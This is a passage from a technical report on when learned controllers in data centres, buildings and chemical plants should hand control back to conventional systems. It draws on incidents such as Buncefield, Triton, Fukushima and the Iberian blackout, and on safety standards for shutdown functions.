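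Researchers also disagree about what to call the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller might instead be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, call their own similar algorithm reinforcement learning. The label matters little for an interlock, since either kind of controller relies on a learned forecast that can be wrong.

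### Learning from errors instead of handing over

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a different learned controller, which Google researchers tested on the fans and water valves of a server floor. Its linear model forecasts temperatures and air pressures in steps of 30 seconds. Fixed limits keep each fan and valve within a safe range and restrict how far it can move in one step. The model uses the median reading from each local group of sensors, so one failed sensor has little effect.

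This controller does measure its prediction error. When an error exceeds two standard deviations, the software uses that example to update the model, so that it learns from surprising data without being swamped by data from hours of steady operation. If errors are normally distributed, about one reading in 20 would pass this threshold even if nothing were wrong, so the threshold would be far too low for triggering a handover.

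Updating the model can also hide a fault. If a valve sticks, the model may learn that commands to that valve have no effect, and the controller may make neighbouring units work harder. Cooling continues and the prediction error falls, so nobody receives an alarm about the valve. To detect this, an interlock would need to record the errors before each update, or compare the plant with a second model that does not learn.

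The experiment also showed that a model can fit past data well and still be a poor basis for control. The researchers trained one version on a week of records from the conventional controllers and another on three hours of data collected while the software varied the fans and valves at random within safe limits. Each version then ran the floor for about a day. When conditions were close to their targets, power and water cost about 7 percent less under the version trained on three hours of data. That version also kept conditions close to target more often, in 86 percent of readings rather than 77 percent. The conventional controllers had varied their settings so little that a week of their records contained less information about the settings' effects than three hours of random variation did.

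### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues had the same problem when they adapted Google's cooling algorithm for two sites run with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. The sites were a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Trane's rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, and the first learned models' predictions did not depend on the settings at all. The models could still forecast well while that controller ran the cooling, because the settings rarely changed. A residual monitor running on such a model in shadow mode would show little error until the model took control.

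The researchers tested whether each model responded to changes in the settings as cooling engineers expected, for example by predicting higher energy use when too many chillers ran at low load. They eventually trained only on data from periods of learned control, although they had about ten times as much from rule-based control. To keep the data varied, the controller tried a promising but uncertain action in 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. These actions had to pass the same constraint checks as any other.

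For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and cooling demand, the learned controller used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use complex. This is a stricter comparison than Google's, because the two controllers ran in the same season and Trane had tuned its rules beforehand. The saving was smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was near full capacity and the controller had fewer choices.

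Luo and colleagues also publish the most detailed handover rules of any system in this section. Trane's rules control the plant by default, and an operator has to flip a switch to allow learned control. Control returns to the rules in any of these cases:

- The learned controller breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
- It produces no action, because of a software fault or because no action satisfies all the constraints.
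- Either company disconnects it by hand. Trane then has to flip the switch again before it can resume.

Under the second rule, the model's uncertainty can trigger a handover. If the ten networks disagree so much that every action might break a limit, the software discards every action and rule-based control takes over. In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, by contrast, an empty list of candidate models permitted every action.

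The controller had no separate rule for prediction error, although safety depended on accurate predictions. It had 59 constraints on its actions, which the software could enforce exactly. Another 24 constraints applied to measurements such as water temperature. Luo and colleagues write that the controller satisfies these if its prediction model is correct. They retrained the model every day, so engineers would have had to keep rechecking any bound on its error.

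Some violations occurred because a few limits were so tight that the plant also broke them under Trane's own rules. Switching from the model to those rules would not have brought the plant back within these limits, which the companies later corrected.

The controller also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F in the pipe. This saved energy, but if the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm, and the constraint check would not have detected it because it used the same sensor. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor would also have made the 47 °F setting wrong until the model learned the change.

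### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. One distillation column there uses heat to separate butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The column's liquid level has to stay steady, and using waste heat from elsewhere in the plant saves steam. Rain and sudden temperature changes disturb the balance. Conventional control could not compensate, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura.

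The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began in 2020. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error. Engineers built a simulation of the plant from its design information (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa's vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the algorithm needed only about 30 learning trials on the simulation.

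The companies then tested the controller on a year of plant records, according to *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), a collection of seven case summaries from a council of three Japanese ministries. Engineers checked whether the controller was stable and what it did at times when the plant had had problems. Such records can expose a strange command, but they cannot show how the column would have responded to it, because the operators had chosen different valve settings. The next check was more informative because it used the running plant. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's proposals and entered by hand the ones they accepted.

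The controller operated the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January 2022 until the plant closed for scheduled maintenance. All the product met its specification, and Control Global reports that nobody had to take over manually.

The plant's existing protections stayed in force throughout, including the control system's alarms and interlocks, emergency shutdown devices and fire protection. Fixed rules also limited the controller's commands to a safe range. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa does not list the individual trips or their settings, and it mentions planned responses if the AI system malfunctions without describing them.

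### Operators as the fallback

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that operators can stop the learned controller and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. For these two valves, that means adjusting them by hand. ENEOS Materials chose this column because no conventional controller worked well on it, so there was no proven automatic fallback. Google and Trane, by contrast, already had rule-based controllers that could run the whole plant.

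A manual fallback depends on operators being willing to use it. During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, so the calls evidently ended with the learned controller still running. The test conditions may have discouraged a handover, because success required at least 30 days entirely under AI control. The staff say that operators are now comfortable with the system. Their comfort prevents needless stops, but it could also make them slower to intervene when the controller is wrong, and they now get much less practice at adjusting the valves.

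None of the published handover arrangements for the column uses prediction error or the model's uncertainty. The descriptions mention no forecast that a monitor could compare with the plant's behaviour. Engineers could produce a forecast by running the training simulation alongside the column as a digital twin, but they would first have to measure the simulation's error.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year and used 40 percent less steam than manual control. The saving is relative to the steam operators had used to maintain the column's level, so it does not apply to the whole plant.

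Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same model stayed in use. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the 2022 maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. In the later interview, it says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If so, the 35-day trial tested a different model from the one that ran for the following year.

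According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. He speaks for the operator, but he gave the talk at a Yokogawa conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article. His claim also covers only model-related problems, so the system may still have had sensor faults, lost connections or precautionary stops.

### A controller for nine valves

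ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, and the AI company Preferred Networks have put a larger system into continuous operation on another butadiene unit. According to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*, it monitors 13 main quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, and adjusts nine valves at once. Continuous operation followed a two-day trial in 2021 and repeated further tests.

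The ministries' 2021 case summaries include a design by the same two companies in which the learned model's commands go straight to the plant. The designers limited the commands to a safe range and kept separate interlocks and safety valves. They also required the system to show when the plant was operating outside the range of the training data, and limited how often it could wrongly classify unfamiliar conditions as familiar. The council does not state that limit.

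This requirement covers a cause of model error not mentioned in the ENEOS Materials arrangements. However, the summary specifies only a display, not an automatic handover. Like GURU's nearest-neighbour score, a test of familiarity can miss errors in familiar conditions.

### How often the failsafe acted

The table compares what the published accounts say about handover in each system.

| System | Prediction error | Model's own uncertainty | Plant limits | Operator |
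|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | No rule described | Removes actions | Broken constraint causes a failover | Can end AI control at any time |
| Buildings run with Trane | No rule described | Removes actions, and the rules take over if none is left | Violation beyond a tolerance causes a handover | Either company can disconnect it |
| ENEOS Materials column | No rule described | No rule described | Existing alarms and interlocks protect the plant | Can stop the AI |
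| ENEOS and Preferred Networks design | No rule described | Display warns of unfamiliar conditions | Limited commands and separate interlocks | Monitors the plant |

Gamble and Gao don't say how many failovers occurred. Neither do Luo and colleagues, but they mention that the learned controller was sometimes "kicked out" and that this helped them find faulty data. They also found control cycles in which conflicting constraints left no permitted action. Their system therefore did hand over control automatically in service, at least partly because of bad data and badly specified limits.

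The alternating days add about 90 changes of control at each site. These changes show that the plants could switch controllers routinely, but they are weaker evidence about emergencies because they were scheduled rather than triggered by a fault.

For the distillation column, the only published count is zero manual takeovers in 35 days. If takeovers happen at random with a constant average rate, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate is one every 12 days. Four years without a takeover would lower the limit to about one every 16 months, but neither company has published a count for that period. Engineers would learn little about the failsafe even from a confirmed zero, because the handover would not have been tested.

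## When the failsafe fails or does harm: Buncefield, Triton, Fukushima and the Iberian blackout

A model-error interlock transfers control to conventional protection on the assumption that this protection works and makes the plant safer. That assumption failed in four incidents, none of which involved a learned model. In the Buncefield fuel depot fire of 2005, the shutdown device was out of order. In the Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, intruders had gained access to the shutdown system. In the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 and the Iberian blackout of 2025, protective equipment operated according to its rules and made a bad situation worse.

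### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

Tank 912 at Buncefield, north of London, could hold 6,000 cubic metres of petrol. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and could sound three alarms as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch, set above those alarm levels, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, gives the times of events on the night of 10 to 11 December 2005.

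| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | A pipeline begins delivering petrol to the tank |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, so the displayed level stops rising while the tank keeps filling |
| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank's roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump, and the vapour explodes almost at once |

More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then, and in the still air the vapour had spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks.

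All three gauge alarms depended on the stuck gauge, so none could sound. The high-level switch failed for a different reason. After each test, a padlock had to hold its test lever in the working position, but the manufacturer didn't explain this to the installer. The installer's staff left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. Without the padlock, a periodic test meant to find faults could leave the lever in a position that disabled the switch, or the lever could fall into that position afterwards.

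### What a comparison of levels could have revealed

The tank was filling at 550 cubic metres an hour, or about 9 cubic metres a minute. A digital twin could have calculated the contents from the flow, and a monitor could have raised an alarm when the calculation and the gauge differed by 60 cubic metres, or 1 percent of the tank's capacity. The alarm would have sounded at about 03:12, nearly two and a half hours before the overflow. Such a check needs no machine learning, and the Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, which might have alerted the supervisors in time.

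The comparison needs a flow measurement that does not come from the gauge. The supervisors had no access to flow readings for this pipeline and could estimate the flow only from how fast the tank was filling. A twin with the same information would have calculated zero flow from the stuck gauge, and the residual would have stayed at zero. The twin would also have needed the outflow rate, because tanks could fill from the pipeline while supplying the road tankers.

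Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. With 300 cubic metres of space left in a tank, that increase would cut the time to overflow from 33 minutes to 20.

Even with a timely alarm, the supervisors would have needed a way to stop the petrol. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. To stop this pipeline, they could telephone another terminal or have someone use a manual call point at the depot next door. Otherwise they depended on the high-level switch, which was disabled. A telephone call at 03:12 would have been enough, but a model-error trip that worked through the disabled switch would not have stopped the flow, however early it detected the error.

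The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always log the fault. A record of residuals would have made the pattern obvious. However, staff may soon treat a weekly alarm as routine if they can clear it in a minute, so someone must also be responsible for finding the cause.

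According to the regulators, the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, which was often inoperable, and this in turn made the site more dependent on the gauge. In 2004 the tank stayed in use for about three months even though staff knew its high-level switch was not working. Five companies were later convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. If a trip serves as the failsafe for a learned controller, it makes sense to take the controller out of service whenever the trip is out of service.

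### How often to test a trip

At Buncefield, a safety device that rarely had to act failed when it was needed. Engineers check that such devices still work by proof testing, which means periodically testing them for faults that stay hidden in normal operation. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the longer a device goes untested, the more likely it is to have developed a hidden fault.

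Suppose dangerous faults occur at random at a rate of λ per year, and the device is in working order just after a test. After t years, the probability that it has failed is about λt, as long as that number is small. Over a test interval of T years, the probability rises steadily from zero to λT, so on average

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to a shutoff valve with an illustrative rate of 0.016 dangerous faults a year. HSE calculates the four-year case, and the same formula gives the others.

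| Full test every | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1 year | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 2 years | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 4 years | 0.032 | 0.064 |

Testing the valve every year instead of every four years reduces its failures from about one demand in 31 to one in 125, which moves it from the SIL 1 range to SIL 2.

A full test closes the valve and so interrupts production. Many plants therefore add partial tests, which move the valve a little to check that it isn't stuck. In HSE's example, a partial test can find faults that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year. The other 0.007 stay hidden until the plant shuts down every four years. With partial tests every three months, the average is

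(0.009 × 0.25)/2 + (0.007 × 4)/2 ≈ 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015.

This is less than half of 0.032, but more frequent partial tests would barely lower it further. One full test a year does better than any number of partial tests, because the faults that partial tests miss account for nearly all of the figure. Even hourly partial tests would leave it at 0.014.

The formula also holds only when demands are much rarer than tests, which may not be true with a noisy model-error monitor. If the monitor trips the plant every month, multiplying 12 demands a year by 0.032 gives about one failed trip every two and a half years, which greatly overstates the failure rate. Each successful trip also tests the valve, so a hidden fault lasts only about two weeks before a demand exposes it. Failed trips then occur about as often as faults, or once in 62 years. The disadvantage is that operators discover each fault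 when the valve fails on demand.

The formula λT/2 leaves out the kind of failure seen at Buncefield, where a test left the device disabled. If a fraction p of tests leave the device disabled until the next one, the average probability of failure rises by about p. With p at 0.05, HSE's valve, tested yearly, would have an average probability of failure of about 0.058 instead of 0.008, and more frequent tests could never bring it below 0.05. The remedy is a final check that the device is back in service, preferably by a second person.

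HSE lists other reasons why tests miss faults. Some components cannot be tested while the plant is running, some cannot be tested without destroying them, and some test methods do not cover every way a device can fail. Engineers can give a model-error interlock a false forecast to test whether its software sends a trip signal, but they still have to check that the valve closes.

### When one cause disables two protections

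A second valve in the same pipe should reduce the risk, since either valve can stop the flow. If the two fail independently and staff test both every four years, the probability that both have failed t years after a test is (λt)². Its average over the test interval T is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0014 for HSE's valve, which is 23 times lower than with one valve.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the faults disable both valves at once, perhaps because the same dirt clogs them or the same technician reassembles them wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared faults alone contribute 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.0032, and the total is about 0.0043. The second valve now cuts the probability of failure by a factor of 7 instead of 23, and a third identical valve would reduce it very little further.

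One Buncefield supervisor had asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. If the same contractor had fitted another switch of the same design, it would probably have lacked its padlock too. HSE recommends protections that use different technology, such as relief valves, and are physically separate, with independent utilities, maintenance and test procedures. For a fuel tank, that could mean a float switch and a radar gauge from different suppliers, each tested by different people.

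### Triton: malicious software in the shutdown system

In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in an emergency. Chemistry World reports that the US Treasury places the plant in Saudi Arabia, and Dark Reading (2020) reports that six controllers were infected. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) is the most useful official summary.

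According to the FBI, the attackers used the software against the plant in June 2017 and again in August. Bugs in the malicious software then caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went to a safe state. Staff investigated the shutdown and found the intrusion. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees.

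The failsafe worked partly because the attackers had made mistakes. The FBI writes that the software gave them complete remote control of the safety system. If the plant had then entered a dangerous state, serious damage and deaths could have followed.

Proof testing offers little protection against an attacker, who can wait until the day after a test. The formula λT/2 describes only faults that occur at random. Adding copies of the same controller doesn't help either, because they share the same software, whereas a spring-loaded relief valve has no software to attack.

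The attackers reached the safety controllers through the plant's other networks, so the shutdown system was not independent even though it had its own hardware. The FBI therefore advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets and never connect the safety systems' engineering computers to any other network. If another program needs data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing in.

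This advice bears directly on learned control. A twin needs a great deal of plant data and may run on computers far from the site, as Google's cooling system did. A one-way gateway can supply the data safely. The monitor is harder to place, because it has to be able to trip the plant. One answer is a single wire that carries a current as long as the monitor is satisfied. If the current stops, the plant trips, and nobody can use the wire to change a setpoint or load a program. The permissions would then look like this:

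| Part | What it receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and learned controller | Plant data, including safety readings sent out through the gateway | Ordinary control valves, within fixed limits |
| Model-error monitor | The twin's forecasts and readings from its own sensors | Which controller is in charge, and the current in one trip wire |
| Shutdown logic | Readings from its own sensors, and the trip wire | Shutdown valves and breakers |

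An intruder who took over the monitor could cause needless trips or block a model-error trip, but could not disable the limit trips. This worst case is tolerable on a plant that is safe when it stops.

The attack also supports latching trips. The investigation of the shutdown exposed the intrusion, and staff would have had less reason to look for a cause if the plant had restarted by itself a few minutes later.

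### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: valves that closed without power

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi tripped as designed when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, but they still produced decay heat. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers to remove it. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of cold water, condenses and flows back without pumps. The American Nuclear Society notes that a condenser of this type holds enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

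Each condenser had four motor-driven valves on its pipes, two inside the reactor's containment and two outside. The inner motors ran on alternating current (AC) from the emergency generators and the outer ones on direct current (DC) from the battery system. If a pipe broke, a detector signalled the valves to close so that reactor steam would not escape. Its designers followed the usual fail-safe principle, so a loss of DC power to the detector also triggered the signal.

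But the motors also needed power. The 2014 *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident*, by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, shows why the order of the power failures mattered.

| What lost power first | What the valve did |
|---|---|
| The detector | It received the signal to close while its motor still had power, so it closed |
| The valve's motor | It stayed where it was |
| The detector, then the motor before the valve had finished moving | It stopped partly open |

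The regulator's analysis and the 2015 account by the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, give the following times.

| Time | Event at Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 14:52 | The condensers start automatically |
| About 15:03 | Operators stop both condensers, then control the reactor's pressure by hand |
| 15:36–15:37 | The largest tsunami wave arrives, just after operators have stopped the condenser again |
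| Next 10 to 15 minutes | Battery power fails, and the control room loses its readings |
| 18:18 | Some indicator lights come back. Operators open the outer valves of one condenser and see steam, but it soon stops |
| 20:07 | A gauge in the reactor building shows a pressure of about 70 bar, far too high for the fire pumps |
| 21:30 | Operators try the condenser again without success |
| 04:00 next day | A fire engine begins pumping fresh water into the reactor |
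| 15:36 next day | An explosion damages the reactor building |

TEPCO, the plant's operator, adds that staff closed one of the outer valves again at 18:25. The steam had stopped, and they suspected that the inner valves might be shut.

The regulator concluded that one outer valve on each condenser had closed because the detector lost power. Nobody in the control room had closed these valves, yet one of them showed as fully closed when the lights came back. The inner valves on one condenser probably stayed open, because their motors lost power first. The regulator could not tell whether the inner valves also stayed open on the other condenser, which the operators tried to restart that evening.

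Two official inquiries had already disagreed about this. The Japanese government's committee thought the fail-safe logic had left the inner valves only slightly open, too little for the condenser to cool the reactor properly. The parliamentary commission rejected this because the generators charged the batteries, so battery power should have been available for as long as generator power was. It blamed hydrogen from the damaged core, which could have blocked the condenser's tubes. The regulator found the committee's sequence possible because the electrical panels were in different places and did not all flood at once. It could not confirm that the sequence happened. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the power loss had closed the isolation valves almost completely.

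The fail-safe logic was only one reason for the loss of cooling. The IAEA dates the loss to when the operators last stopped the condenser by hand, just before the tsunami. This was a routine step in controlling the pressure, and they had good reason to expect that they could restart the condenser. The logic then closed more valves on the same pipes just as the control room went dark, so the operators could not see what had happened.

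Closing the valves is right if a pipe has broken, but wrong if the pipes are sound and the condenser is the reactor's last means of cooling. A detector without power cannot show which is true. Suppose a pipe has broken in one of every 1,000 cases where the detector loses power, and all other cooling has failed in one of every 100. If the two are unrelated, automatic closure removes the last cooling about ten times for every broken pipe it isolates. That could still be acceptable if a broken pipe were far more dangerous than losing the last cooling, but designers have to compare the two.

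Designers can then make the safe state depend on the plant's condition. The valves might close only when a working detector reports a break, or only when another cooling system is confirmed to be running. If the detector loses power, the valves could stay where they are while an alarm sounds. The drawback is that a real break during a blackout would keep leaking until someone closed a valve by hand.

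A model-error interlock needs the same treatment. "Shut down" is too vague an instruction for a chemical reactor that gives off heat. Its feed valve should close, while its cooling valve should open and stay open, even if the monitor loses power. Designers should also distinguish a wrong forecast from a missing one. A network fault can stop the twin's data whatever the state of the plant, so switching to a fallback controller with its own sensors may be a better response than a trip.

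### The Iberian blackout: trips that caused more trips

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. According to Digital Substation, the lost demand was 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to carry out the main investigation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, centred on a rapid rise in voltage.

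Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants typically absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When such a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power as well as supplying energy, and the voltage rose.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, describes two episodes of oscillation on the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The collapse itself took less than 90 seconds.

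| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones reduce output or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, and the grid loses another 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW trips in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
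| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three large trips totaled 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of Spain's demand. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That was 21 seconds after the transformer tripped.

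The highest voltage allowed in normal operation was almost the same as the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spanish rules at times allowed up to 435 kilovolts, above the normal European range of 380 to 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. The panel also found that some protection was set below the required level and some acted with no time delay.

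One wrong setting can cause correctly set plants to trip, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the voltage is 433 kilovolts, and every 100 megawatts that trips raises it by 1 kilovolt. A 400-megawatt plant is required to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts but trips at 433, which raises the voltage to 437. A 700-megawatt plant correctly set to 435 then trips, raising the voltage to 444, and a 900-megawatt plant correctly set to 440 trips too. All 2,000 megawatts would have stayed connected if the first plant had been set to 435. A short delay on the first plant's protection might also have been enough, if the voltage passed 433 only briefly.

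The actual sequence is less certain than this. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the panel traced some of the trips to overvoltage protection but could not establish the cause of most of them. Many rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could hardly observe, also disconnected. The panel is more confident about the overall mechanism, in which each loss of generation raised the voltage and led to further losses.

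The grid's failsafe could not stop the cascade. Automatic schemes disconnect consumers when the frequency falls, a sign that generation is too low. They worked as designed, but the frequency fell only once the cascade was well under way. Disconnecting consumers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Operators could lower the voltage with coils called shunt reactors, and about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. They had to connect the rest by hand and didn't have enough time to do so.

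Each trip may well have protected the equipment behind it. The mistake was to assume that what is safe for one plant is also safe for the grid. The main engineering response is to require ride-through, which means that equipment must stay connected during a disturbance of a specified size and length. The panel recommends checking generators' protection settings and extending ride-through to small solar systems. Enlit reports that the checks should cover voltage thresholds and minimum time delays. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already called for a review of the overvoltage settings on the lines that connect power plants to the grid.

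Plants can't ride through high voltage indefinitely, because it eventually damages equipment. The panel therefore also wants a wider margin between operating voltage and the trip settings. If Spain kept to the European maximum of 420 kilovolts, that margin would be 15 to 20 kilovolts, up from 5 at most. The panel also recommends requiring plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and switching shunt reactors automatically. In its simulations, more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more heavy spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The panel also asks grid operators to investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, when a wrong setting does little harm.

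Model-error interlocks could create a similar risk if many plants use the same learned controller, even if each interlock passes every test on its own. Suppose 40 solar plants of 50 megawatts each share one model, and unusual weather makes its forecasts wrong everywhere at once. If every interlock disconnects its plant, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts within seconds, about as much as in the three Spanish trips.

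A fallback controller avoids this by keeping the plant connected and helping to hold the voltage. A plant that has to stop can often do so in stages. If each of the 40 plants reduced its output evenly over ten minutes, the grid would lose 200 megawatts a minute, which gives other generators time to respond. The reduction can't take longer than the plant's safety margin allows, so equipment that must stop within seconds still has to trip. Grid operators would then need to know how many of those plants rely on the same model.

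## What safety standards and regulators require

Nine government agencies have advised operators of critical infrastructure to decide in advance when a learned system should lose control of a plant, but they have not explained how to set the threshold. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the advice on 3 December in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with two other US agencies and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and covers operational technology, which is the equipment and software that control physical processes.

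### Thresholds without a method

The agencies ask operators to identify thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when a learned system's performance or safety falls too low. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.

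It is unclear how strictly to read the advice about human control. Google's operators could enter new cooling settings by hand, but nobody can approve a microgrid command every 3.2 milliseconds. In its announcement of the guidance, the US National Security Agency (2025), one of the nine agencies, asks for a human in the loop only for critical decisions, which would leave routine commands to the controller. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason to make the handover automatic.

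The agencies give numerical targets only in a fictional example about predicting generator failures. These targets include an 80 percent limit on network bandwidth and a 25 percent cut in downtime, but no limit on prediction error. The agencies suggest monitoring such a system with statistical process control, the family of methods that includes the CUSUM test, but give no threshold. They also advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

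No single error threshold could suit every plant, since an error of 2 centimetres means something different in a tank and in a paper machine. But the agencies could have given engineers a procedure for working back from a plant's limit to the largest tolerable error, as in the tank example. They do not appear to have published one since. The guide that CISA (2026) and other US agencies released in April 2026 covers access controls, supply chains and related security measures for operational technology, rather than tolerable prediction errors.

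Manual control may also be a weaker failsafe than the guidance implies. The agencies warn that operators can lose the skills they need when an AI system fails. Only 15 percent of respondents to a survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure is not specific to learned control, but a plant that relies on manual control should test how long its staff can sustain it.

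### What a shutdown function has to prove

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under both, engineers first work out how much risk reduction a hazard needs. They then specify the shutdown function, including what it measures, when it acts, how quickly it must finish and which safety integrity level (SIL) it must reach.

To claim a given safety integrity level, an interlock needs a low enough probability of random hardware failure, and often some redundancy. To address systematic failures, the standards prescribe methods of specification, review, testing and change control that become stricter at higher levels.

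These methods suit a rule such as "close the inlet valve when the level passes 9 metres", which a reviewer can trace from the specification to a line of the program and then to a test. A neural network trained to recognise dangerous trends has no line of code that a reviewer could match to a rule in this way. The specification would also have to define a dangerous trend, and engineers who could define it exactly could often program the rule directly.

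The software part of IEC 61508 (2010) marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, though designers may still use it if they justify the choice to the assessor. The entry covers only fault correction and gives no method for assessing a modern neural network.

Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. At 95 percent confidence, a claim of SIL 1 requires about 30 demands in a row without a failure, SIL 2 about 300, and SIL 3 about 3,000. A tank that needs its trip once in ten years would take 3,000 years to produce 300 demands, so most of the tests would have to use simulated ones. The evidence would then depend on how well the simulator represents real emergencies.

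The tests also apply only to the version tested. IEC requires engineers to analyse the effect of any change to a safety system before making it. The cooling controller in the Trane buildings retrained every day, and a shutdown function that did the same would need a new analysis every day.

### New standards for AI in safety functions

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC published a technical report on this problem, TR 5469, in January 2024. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the three uses of AI that it covers:

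- AI inside a safety function
- equipment under AI control, with a conventional safety function to protect it
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and suitable ones exist. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A short decision tree might belong in class I, while the class of a large neural network depends on what its developers can demonstrate about it.

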